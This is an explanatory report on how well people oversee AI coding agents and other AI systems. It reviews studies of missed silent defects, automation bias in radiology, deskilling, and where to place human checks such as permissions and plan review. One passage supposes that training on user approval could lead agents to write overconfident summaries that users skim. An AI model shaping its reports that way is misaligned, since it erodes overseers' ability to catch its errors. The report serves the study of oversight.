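The beginner and advanced groups were tiny. Their percentages correspond to roughly two of 12 defects fixed by the beginners and eight of 14 by the advanced programmers. If the advanced group had fixed two fewer, its rate would have been 43%, close to that of the intermediate group. The correlation between skill and defects fixed was 0.34, which was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.041).

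The defects also varied in difficulty. Nine of 12 participants fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 noticed that a scheduling function merged classes that ran back to back. At the average rates, a participant given the hardest pair of defects they could have been assigned would fix 17%, while one given the easiest pair would fix 63%. That difference is slightly larger than the gap between beginners and advanced programmers. The researchers balanced the order of tasks across participants, so an uneven draw is unlikely to explain the entire gap, but in groups of six or seven it could explain some of it.

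People who often delegated multi-step tasks to AI did no better than those who rarely did. With 36 participants, this result can't rule out a modest benefit from practice, perhaps not much smaller than the apparent benefit of Python skill. The experiment also tested only general practice, because the researchers had set up the agent for the study and nobody had used it before. A developer who has learned over hundreds of sessions that Claude Code tends to mishandle a certain kind of database change couldn't have used that knowledge here.

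### Choosing the right check

The researchers traced what participants did in the 71 silent-defect tasks with a recorded outcome:

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required automatic checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, for a total of 28. Most failures happened because people chose an uninformative check. In 23 tasks, they reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. Neither would have exposed the refund error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it, because the total should then be zero. A test with a cancelled charge sounds relevant but would also have missed the error.

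Someone who knows how refunds work is more likely to think of that test, and someone who knows Python can also find the error by reading the code. This may be how knowledge of the work raises the catch rate, though Dissanayake and colleagues don't break these steps down by skill.

Practice during the session had a different effect. Participants made extra checks in about 91% of silent-defect tasks in both rounds, but they recognised 31% of the defects in the first round and 54% in the second. Of the defects that their own checks had exposed, they recognised 11 of 15 in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second. They had seen their first-round results by the second round, and one participant said that failing a task "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Developers at work are seldom told which silent defects they missed, so ordinary practice may not bring the same improvement.

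### Confidence and time spent

Participants were usually confident even when they had missed a silent defect, and hardly more confident when they had fixed one. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.30 out of five when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. Seeing their results barely lowered their average confidence on these tasks, from 4.17 to 4.09. Less skilled programmers weren't correspondingly less confident, so a team can't rely on beginners to ask for help when a task is beyond them.

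Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found a similar problem among 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition the program must satisfy, such as that a refund can't exceed the original charge. The programmers judged correct AI-written assertions with 74% accuracy and incorrect ones with 49%, and were about equally confident in both cases. If each judgment was either right or wrong, they caught 49% of the bad assertions and rejected 26% of the good ones, which gives a sensitivity (*d′*) of only about 0.6. Plain-language explanations didn't help overall.

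People were better at judging how thoroughly they had checked, at least when comparing their own tasks. Sixteen of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other. They rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the task in which they fixed the defect. Ratings were much less useful for comparing people, because someone who generally gave high ratings didn't necessarily check more than someone who gave low ones.

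Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Longer checking may have helped, but participants who found a defect also had to repair the code and test it again. Comparing tasks also suggests that time alone isn't enough. The billing task had the highest catch rate and the shortest average time, at 6.1 minutes. People spent 8.7 minutes on the scheduling task, and all but one missed its defect.

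### After a visible failure

Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) in tasks right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure makes people check carefully again, but that a single success may be enough to end this.

The researchers call the result suggestive because only six people were in the group with an intervening task. Their overall figures imply that participants fixed 14 of these 35 defects, not 13. If the extra fix belongs to the smaller group, that group's rate doubles to 18%.

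Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure. If a failure only made people more careful for one task, their catch rate should then have returned to about 39%, but it dropped to 9%. Perhaps an agent that recovers from a failure seems more trustworthy than one that never failed, or the six people may have been weaker at finding defects. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but that adjustment can't correct for differences between people. In the earlier spacecraft experiment, students who had seen one failure checked slightly more readings than the others throughout a two-hour session, so the extra care doesn't always fade so fast.

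### Years of programming and security flaws

Years on the job are a less precise measure of knowledge than skill at the particular task. For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers, mostly freelancers, build part of a website with user accounts. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third the paid version. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security, then scored the working submissions from 0 to 5 on how well they avoided common weaknesses, such as badly stored passwords.

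More experienced programmers wrote somewhat safer code. In the full model, about five extra years of programming raised the odds of avoiding each weakness by 23%, although the paper also gives a figure of 43%. At the lower figure, five more years would raise a typical free Gemini user's score from about 2.1 points to 2.4. Developers who reported security experience averaged 1.95 points and the rest averaged 2.20, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. "Security experience" could mean anything from a short course to a job in the field, which may be why it predicted so little.

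These scores measure the finished code, so they don't show how often developers caught Gemini's mistakes. An experienced developer could score well without catching any, by asking Gemini for safer code from the start or by writing more of the code personally.

Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, watched 14 professional developers work with Gemini's command-line agent on tasks that didn't mention security. Two caught a security problem. One noticed that the agent's code would let any user edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and it raised a type of attack the developer hadn't considered. The two had started working as developers at different stages in the spread of AI tools, and Bappy and colleagues conclude that experience didn't reliably predict who would find problems. But even a strong relationship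 would be hard to detect from only two catches, and none of the developers had more than five years' experience.

Several of the developers who missed problems had described the relevant risks in an interview just beforehand. Evidently, people who know about a type of fault don't always look for it while they are trying to get something working.

### Expertise in 400,000 Claude Code sessions

Anthropic examined expertise on a much larger scale in its June 2026 study, which covered about 235,000 people. A model read each transcript and rated how well the user seemed to understand the task, on a five-level scale from novice to expert. It considered how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way around.

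A typical prompt set off more actions in expert sessions than in novice ones and led to more output, about 3,200 words compared with 600. Experts therefore had about five times as much text to check after each prompt.

Their sessions also ended better. A model judged from the transcript whether users had achieved what they set out to do. For Anthropic's strictest measure, "verified success", the transcript also had to contain hard evidence, such as passing tests or a commit (a saved change to the code) that matched the task. The table compares sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, by people in the same broad type of occupation:

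| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to bring most of the benefit.

The study counted a session as having hit trouble if it contained clear signs of failure, such as errors, failed tests, repeated attempts or a frustrated user. Novices reached verified success in 4% of these sessions and experts in 15%. This is the closest the study comes to measuring how well people correct an agent's mistakes. However, these mistakes were already visible, so the comparison doesn't measure how well people catch defects that leave no such signs.

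Experts also seem to have gotten stuck on harder problems than novices did, since the average estimated value of a troubled session roughly doubled from the bottom of the expertise scale to the top. Anthropic compared sessions within the same band of value, but tasks that would cost the same on a freelance market can still differ in difficulty.

### Why the link to success is partly circular

The model rated expertise partly by whether users corrected Claude, and correcting Claude also makes a session more likely to succeed. Suppose equally knowledgeable people each face one fault in Claude's work, and half of them happen to notice it. Those who notice correct Claude, so the model rates them as more expert, and 40% of their sessions succeed. The others say nothing and get lower ratings, and 20% of their sessions succeed. The people rated as more expert would succeed twice as often, even though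 everyone knew the same amount.

Requests for verification create a similar overlap. A user who tells Claude to run the tests may look more expert for asking, and if the tests pass, the transcript contains the hard evidence needed for verified success. A user with equally good code who never asks for tests may look less expert and lack that evidence. Anthropic's controls for the type and value of the work don't remove this overlap, because it comes from what people do within the session.

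The link is only partly circular, since precise directions can show real knowledge and lead to better work. Researchers could estimate it better by rating people's expertise from an earlier session or a separate test, then seeing how they did on a new task. The existing comparison by occupation is less circular because it doesn't depend on who corrected whom. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%. The two groups reached at least partial success at nearly the same rate, 89% and 88%.

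Anthropic concludes that knowledge of the subject matters more than the ability to code. Skilled Python programmers did have an advantage in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, but the instructions there listed every requirement, so knowing about gyms or billing helped participants little, and the ability to read and test code mattered more. At work, instructions often leave out requirements. An accountant who can't read Python might still notice that a refunded customer's balance should be zero.

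Success rates also don't measure how well people catch faults, because people who give clearer instructions may have fewer faults to catch. Suppose novices and experts each run 100 sessions, and both groups catch half of the agent's faults. If faults arise in 40 of the novices' sessions and 20 of the experts', uncaught faults will spoil 20 novice sessions and 10 expert ones. The experts will succeed more often even though they are no better at catching faults.

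A session can also count as a success because nobody caught the fault. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study left 43 silent defects in place, and all 43 had passed the automatic checks. Similar sessions in Claude Code could count as verified successes unless the model reading the transcript spotted the defect that the user missed.

### Radiologists given wrong advice

Medical researchers have tested whether experience protects people from automation bias. In these experiments, the researchers know the right answer for each case and control what advice people see.

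In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) and put each one into a standard category that helps doctors decide what to do next. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

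| Experience | Readers | Accuracy with a correct suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, were more than twice as accurate as inexperienced ones when the AI's suggestion was wrong. They still got more than half of those cases wrong.

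When the suggestion was right, the most and least experienced groups differed by less than three percentage points, so experience made little difference unless the system was wrong. If the same accuracy rates held for a system that was wrong in 1% of cases, the inexperienced readers would be right 79.1% of the time overall and the very experienced ones 81.9%. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy might conclude that it hardly needed experienced staff to supervise the system.

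The exact rates may not carry over to a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the readers were responding to a simulated system. Real systems may be wrong much less than 30% of the time, and readers might have followed rarer errors even more readily because they would have had less reason to doubt the advice. The mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to classify, which would make the advice look more harmful than it was.

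A later study, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), avoids that last problem by pairing every case with both good and bad advice. Twenty trainee radiologists read descriptions of 15 fictional breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. The estimate for each case was sound for some trainees and badly wrong for others, and no trainee saw the same case twice.

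Trainees in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was correct and 45.3% when it was wrong. In cancer cases, their accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. Trainees in their fourth and fifth years, who had all completed a placement in breast imaging, were accurate about 90% of the time whether the estimate was correct or wrong.

The senior trainees could also tell which estimates to distrust. On a five-point scale, their median confidence in the AI's estimate was five when the estimate was sound and one when it was wrong. The junior trainees' medians were four and three. However, the wrong estimates differed from the sound ones by at least 33 percentage points, and smaller errors might have misled the senior trainees too. The trainees read descriptions instead of looking at scans, so the study tested their decisions more than their ability to see a tumour.

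Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists read 20 real scans both with and without commercial software that looks for aneurysms, or bulges in blood vessels. The two readings were at least four weeks apart. The software wrongly flagged some places as aneurysms. The three least experienced readers gave these places the lowest suspicion rating 19 times out of 30 without the software, but only seven times out of 30 with it. The three most experienced readers did so 19 times out of 30 in both cases.

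Although the software's wrong advice misled the inexperienced readers most, they also benefited most from its correct advice. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without the software and all of them with it, while the most experienced readers already found 94% without it.

These results are closer to the case of a developer deciding whether to accept an agent's specific claim, such as that a function contains a bug, than to that of a developer reviewing the agent's code for a silent defect. The reviewer usually hasn't been told where to look, as a reader who dismisses a false alarm has.

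### Training in the use of AI

Training people to use AI critically is different from teaching them more medicine or programming. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, chosen at random, the advice contained deliberate errors in three cases.

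The doctors with sound advice gave the correct leading diagnosis 90.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for those with access to the flawed advice. That gap is an average over six cases, and in three of them the advice was sound for both groups. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the errors lowered accuracy by about 29 percentage points in the other three. The course therefore didn't fully protect the doctors. It may still have helped them, but the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

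As in the coding experiment, confidence may be a poor guide to accuracy. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians using an AI aid were right 62.5% of the time when it suggested the correct diagnosis and 40% when it didn't. They tended to be more confident with the aid than without it, but their confidence was unrelated to whether its suggestion was right.

### Which kind of experience each finding concerns

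The studies differ both in the kind of experience they measured and in what they counted as a good result:

| Kind of experience | Source | What counted as a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at the work | Dissanayake and colleagues | Fixing a silent defect |
| Skill at the work | Dratsch and colleagues, Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, Kim and colleagues | Rejecting wrong advice |
| Years of programming | Jost and colleagues | Secure finished code |
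| Expertise apparent in a transcript | Anthropic | A session that ended in success |
| General practice in delegating to AI | Dissanayake and colleagues | Fixing a silent defect |
| Practice within a session, with feedback | Dissanayake and colleagues | Fixing a silent defect |
| Training in the use of AI | *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | Accurate diagnosis despite wrong advice |

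These studies are small, but together they make a stronger case for knowledge of the work than any one does alone, because skilled people did better in several settings and with different kinds of error. There is less evidence on practice with AI, and none of it covers how long someone has used a particular agent. Among Claude Code users, auto-approval and interruptions both rose with that kind of experience. Longer-term users may have learned things about Claude Code that help them catch its mistakes, but testing this would require planting faults typical of that agent and comparing new and long-standing users with equal knowledge of the work.

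The difference between practice with agents and knowledge of the work matters most when people use an agent for unfamiliar work. A developer with 750 sessions of experience may be good at checking an agent's work on a shop's web pages. If they then ask it to calculate sales tax in a country whose rules they have never read, they may let it run as usual, but they won't know which totals to suspect. An accountant in their first week with the agent might catch more of its tax errors, though they could lose this advantage if relying on the agent erodes their knowledge.

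## How relying on agents affects the skills that oversight needs

A developer who can spot an error in an agent's refund code probably learned to by writing similar code. If agents write most of the code, that developer gets less practice, and a new colleague may never get any. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem more than 40 years ago, when computers were taking over control of factories and aircraft.

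### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, starts from how designers divide the work. They automate whatever they can and leave the rest to a human operator, who has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argues that automation makes both jobs harder:

1. Operators who stop controlling a plant by hand lose the finer parts of the skill, such as timing. After a long spell of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may be an inexperienced one.
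2. Their knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. New operators can't get this knowledge from lessons alone, since it develops through acting on the process and seeing what happens.
3. They don't know the current state of the plant in detail. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for that.
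4. They have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.
5. They can't fully check the computer's decisions either, because it makes them faster and takes more factors into account than a person can. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

Automation removes the easy parts of the job, which gave operators their practice, and leaves the hard ones. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

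She also reports a concern that the operators of her day were "riding on their skills", which they had learned under manual control. Many of the experienced developers in recent studies also learned to program before coding agents existed. People who start now may be worse at catching agents' errors, even after equally long careers.

The argument is weaker for work that can wait, such as most code review. Bainbridge herself says people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure.

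### Losing a skill, never learning it, and not knowing the project

Three different problems can leave a developer unable to check an agent's work, and each needs a different kind of study:

| Problem | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill | A developer who used to write database code well no longer can | Tests of the same people without AI, before and after months of using it, and of similar people who didn't use it |
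| Never learning a skill | A new developer has only ever asked agents for database code | A trial that assigns learners at random to work with or without AI, then tests them all without it |
| Not knowing the project | A skilled developer can't say how their own shop calculates refunds | Questions about code the person is responsible for |

A skilled developer might get to know an unfamiliar project in a few days of reading, while someone who never learned to program might need years.

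### Colonoscopists working without AI

The main evidence that experienced people lose skills after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The AI was on some days and off on others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

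The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before AI was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study compared clinics before and after they introduced AI but had no control group of clinics without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The additional patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have been more rushed. Budzyń and colleagues had no data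 on how long each inspection took and didn't know why 37% of the patients had been referred.

The patients' ages explain little of the fall. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. Age alone could have lowered the rate by six points only if the share of older patients had dropped by about 29 points, but the median age only fell from 62 to 59. Chance may have played a larger part. The two clinics with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which is what we would expect if those initial rates were unusually high by chance.

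The doctors found advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancerous, at about the same rate in both periods, roughly six per 100 patients. So the decline may have been limited to less dangerous growths, but the study was too small to rule out a considerable change in the advanced ones.

The doctors were still getting regular practice, so Bainbridge's explanation, that people lose skills they don't use, doesn't fit these results well. They averaged 42 of these unaided colonoscopies each in the first period and at least 34 in the second, though they may also have done fewer screening colonoscopies, which the study didn't count. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopies with AI. Someone who gets used to waiting for the AI's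 marks may search less actively without them.

In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable explanation, that doctors may spend less effort on spotting growths and more on other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. Replying to this and other letters, Budzyń and colleagues say they designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

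### A newer trial that found no decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through three phases: before they used AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, the researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth that may or may not be an adenoma) at least 5 mm across:

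| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group found polyps at a significantly different rate after using AI than before, so the trial gave no sign that it had taught them to find more or made them worse at it.

However, the trial doesn't rule out a decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval ranges between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, so a drop almost as large as the Polish one remains possible. The trial also had no comparison group, and the inexperienced doctors' final phase came about 17 months after their first, so ordinary practice over that time could have hidden some harm from the AI.

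Both studies could also be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any temporary change in how the Norwegian doctors searched could have worn off. The Norwegian trial also left out polyps smaller than 5 mm, which are the easiest to miss. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection did not decline in the three years after AI was introduced, though that result could also reflect doctors' continued learning.

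*Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence that clinicians lose skills after using AI and found only the Polish study.

### Programmers learning a new library

The evidence is stronger that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. The researchers randomly assigned half to use an AI chat assistant that could write complete solutions on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

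The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. Either way, the effect is large (about 0.74 standard deviations), and chance alone would produce one this big only about 1% of the time. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, partly because some people spent many minutes writing questions to the assistant.

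The gap was largest on debugging questions, which tested whether people could find and explain errors in code. This is the part of the quiz closest to overseeing an agent. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned by dealing with errors. The typical programmer in that group ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI.

How people used the assistant also seemed to matter:

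| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check code | 4 | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI. This suggests that people can use AI and still learn. But participants chose their own approach, and those who asked for explanations may have been keener or better programmers to begin with, so telling everyone to ask for explanations might not have the same effect.

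The experiment lasted about an hour, and the quiz followed immediately, so it doesn't show whether the gap would grow or close over months of work. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm than a chat assistant because they require even less from the user. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it.

### Students questioned about their own code

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. Half worked with an agent that edited their code. The rest had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The researchers measured how well the students knew their own project, not whether they had learned a general skill.

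The agent's users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about the code they had just submitted. Agent users with little background in web programming submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood less of it, so a manager who looked only at the finished work couldn't have told the two groups apart. Students who pasted in the instructions as prompts or accepted the agent's edits automatically also tended to understand less.

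Some questions tested memory more than the ability to oversee. For example, students had to pick out which functions their code contained without looking at it, whereas a developer at work can open the file. The agent's users did worse on three of the four types of question, but not on predicting how the website would behave if a piece of code changed. That type is arguably the closest to what a reviewer does.

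In a second task, participants added features to their own websites without the agent. Those who had used the agent earlier did slightly better because they started with more complete code. After Balepur and colleagues adjusted for this, the earlier agent users did worse. An agent can therefore leave someone with a better program that they are less able to change, which matters if they later have to correct it themselves.

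### Does overseeing make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an August 2026 position paper by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, makes the broadest version of this argument, that "oversight degrades the overseer". It says that people who use agents look for evidence and solve problems themselves less often, so they lose the skills they need to judge the agents' work, and newcomers never develop those skills.

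The paper also describes a feedback loop that Bainbridge did not consider. AI developers often train their systems on users' reactions. If tired or less skilled users approve work because its summary sounds confident, training may produce agents that write more confident summaries and plans that are easier to skim. Users would then examine the work even less.

The evidence supports some parts of this position much better than others. Shen and Tamkin's trial supports the claim that relying on AI can prevent people from learning, at least over an hour. Balepur and colleagues support the claim that agents leave people less familiar with their own code. One observational study found a decline in experts' existing skills, but a later trial did not. The feedback loop is a reasonable prediction, but the paper doesn't show it has happened.

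None of these studies tests the central claim that overseeing is itself harmful. The Polish doctors still carried out the procedure themselves, with the AI pointing things out. Shen and Tamkin's programmers differed in how much of the work they handed over, and those who questioned the AI's code closely, as a good overseer would, did best on the quiz. The harm may come from handing over work without examining it. To test the claim, researchers would have to spend months following people who supervise agents, and measure how many planted errors those people catch.

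Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions and asks people to authorise them as it goes, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These are good reasons to expect adaptation to be difficult, but they don't show that it will fail. The lack of feedback about missed defects may be a greater obstacle than the speed of change.

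### New skills and obsolete ones

Another reply is that people who work with agents learn different skills and can safely forget some old ones. Van de Sande and colleagues compare AI in medicine to calculators and autopilots. They argue that shifting effort from one skill to another is unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is unavailable or wrong.

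Some developers are learning new kinds of work. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI lets them do that they couldn't do before. About 12% described new kinds of work, such as building tools for agents and directing them, while 45% described doing familiar work faster. Developers also reported writing down standards for agents to follow that they had previously kept in their heads. That could improve oversight, since a colleague or a test can check a written rule, such as one about partial refunds. The survey did not measure whether developers caught more errors.

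In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), engineers said that with AI they less often break a large problem into parts, step through code line by line or review colleagues' code. They may still need these skills even if they use them less. The paper suggests that reading code may be becoming less relevant, but says it is unknown whether breaking problems down remains important when directing AI.

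One way to decide which skills overseers can lose is to ask whether they would use them to catch a fault. A developer checking refund code needs to know that rounding each refund separately can make the total differ from the shop's payment records, but doesn't need to remember how Python formats a date, because an error there is easy to see and fix. Shen and Tamkin similarly expect remembering syntax to matter less as AI improves, while debugging, reading code and understanding concepts remain necessary for supervision. The AI group in their study did worse on those necessary skills. In Dissanayake and colleagues' coding experiment, too, people with more Python skill fixed more silent defects.

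Writing instructions for agents may not replace learning to program. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) argues that people need a deep understanding of code to write a precise specification. It also warns that if companies hire fewer junior developers, and those juniors learn less, there will eventually be fewer senior developers able to check agents' work.

### Practice without AI

Bainbridge suggests that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that is impractical, practise on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she recommends teaching general problem-solving strategies instead of set responses. Mitchell and colleagues also want overseers to regularly do their underlying work without AI, and van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off.

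The Polish study gives some reason to doubt that practice without AI is enough. After the clinics introduced AI, their doctors still did 47% of these colonoscopies without it. That is far more unaided practice than most employers would schedule, yet detection fell in those colonoscopies. If AI caused the fall, frequent practice did not prevent it. Practice may work better when people find out what they missed, as Bainbridge's emphasis on feedback implies. For example, a developer could review a change that contains a planted refund error and then be shown where it was. Writing code by hand every Friday would keep up their programming, but it wouldn't show them which of the agent's errors they tend to miss.

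## Where to place human checks

A developer who can't examine everything an agent does has to choose when to look. The best moment depends on what they could notice then, how often they would have to look, and whether they could still prevent or reverse the harm. Suppose the online shop's developer asks an agent to correct a batch of refunds and email new statements to the customers. The developer could check at any of seven points:

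| Place for a check | What a person can detect there | How often it takes their time | Whether they can still undo harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions set in advance | Types of action that are never acceptable, such as deleting payment records | Once per project, plus occasional changes | Nothing has happened yet |
| Plan review | A wrong goal, a missing step or too wide a scope | Once or twice per job | Nothing has happened yet |
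| Prompts for selected actions | A particular action that is dangerous or doesn't fit the task | A few times per job, depending on the selection | They can stop this action, but earlier ones have already run |
| Questions from the agent | Ambiguities that the agent has recognised | Whenever the agent is unsure | Usually, if the agent asks before it does the work that depends on the answer |
| Live monitoring | Any visible mistake, if they are watching at the time | Continuously | Only if they react before the action takes effect |
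| Review before release | Faults in the finished code or the draft statements | Once per change | Yes for code and drafts, but not for emails the agent has already sent |
| Later audit | Patterns across many jobs, and faults that appear only in use | Perhaps monthly | Often not, though they can prevent a repeat |

### Before the agent starts

A permission set once can apply to thousands of later actions, so it works without anyone having to stay alert. According to Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents*, users of some Claude apps can set each type of action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block". They might let Claude read their calendar freely but require approval before it sends an invitation.

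Some companies set similar limits. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) describes how three of Anthropic's customers use Claude Code. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers block the most dangerous commands outright, including those that delete a folder and everything in it. A manager at Garner Health set the automated check not to approve emails or Slack messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, so their habits may not be typical. Garner Health's rule would make the refund agent stop before emailing the statements, but it wouldn't reveal that the totals were wrong.

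Plan review also requires few decisions. Anthropic added it to Claude Code because users sometimes tuned out repeated permission prompts when a task took dozens of actions. Users do seem to engage with plans, since Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of permission prompts.

However, people may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, not because they noticed a danger. A developer who rejects 39 of every 100 plans over their design could still approve every plan that would refund the wrong customers. To measure how well plan review prevents harm, researchers would have to plant harmful steps in plans, as Anthropic planted dangerous commands in permission prompts.

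The best argument for plan review is that corrections take little work at that stage. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends putting human checkpoints where the evidence shows that someone can still change the outcome. If failures tend to begin when a plan grows in scope unnoticed, they take more work to correct once the change is finished. But an agent can still make mistakes while carrying out a sound plan. For example, the developer might approve "correct the refunds and email the statements", and the agent might then load last year's customer list.

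### While the agent works

Prompts for selected actions can catch some of the mistakes that a plan doesn't show. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that permission requests carry stronger warnings or require a second confirmation when an action is hard to undo. A request to delete a file that the developer can restore in seconds would then look different from a request to delete the only copy. Before Claude Code had auto mode, a Nuro engineer built a prototype that made a similar distinction. A small AI model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person on Slack. At that rate, a session of 40 actions would produce about four requests instead of 40.

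The agent's questions can expose problems that no list of risky actions would include. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow in which the agent checks its plan for important choices left open and asks about them before starting work that depends on the answers. The refund agent might ask whether store credit counts as a refund. After ten tool calls or five minutes of work, the workflow also makes the agent review its results before reporting to the user.

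*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also advises on how to word such requests so that engineers don't learn to ignore them. A good request states what is at stake, asks something the person can answer in one line, lists the options, recommends one and explains why the software can't decide alone. The recommendation saves time, but a tired reviewer may accept it without thinking. If the developer replies an hour later, other work may also have changed the files, and the answer may no longer fit.

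Software can also call for a review when the agent doesn't. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) suggests that the program coordinating several agents should alert a person when it detects unusual behaviour or rising costs. Such an alert might reveal an agent stuck in a loop, but it would probably miss a wrong refund formula, which costs no more to run than a right one.

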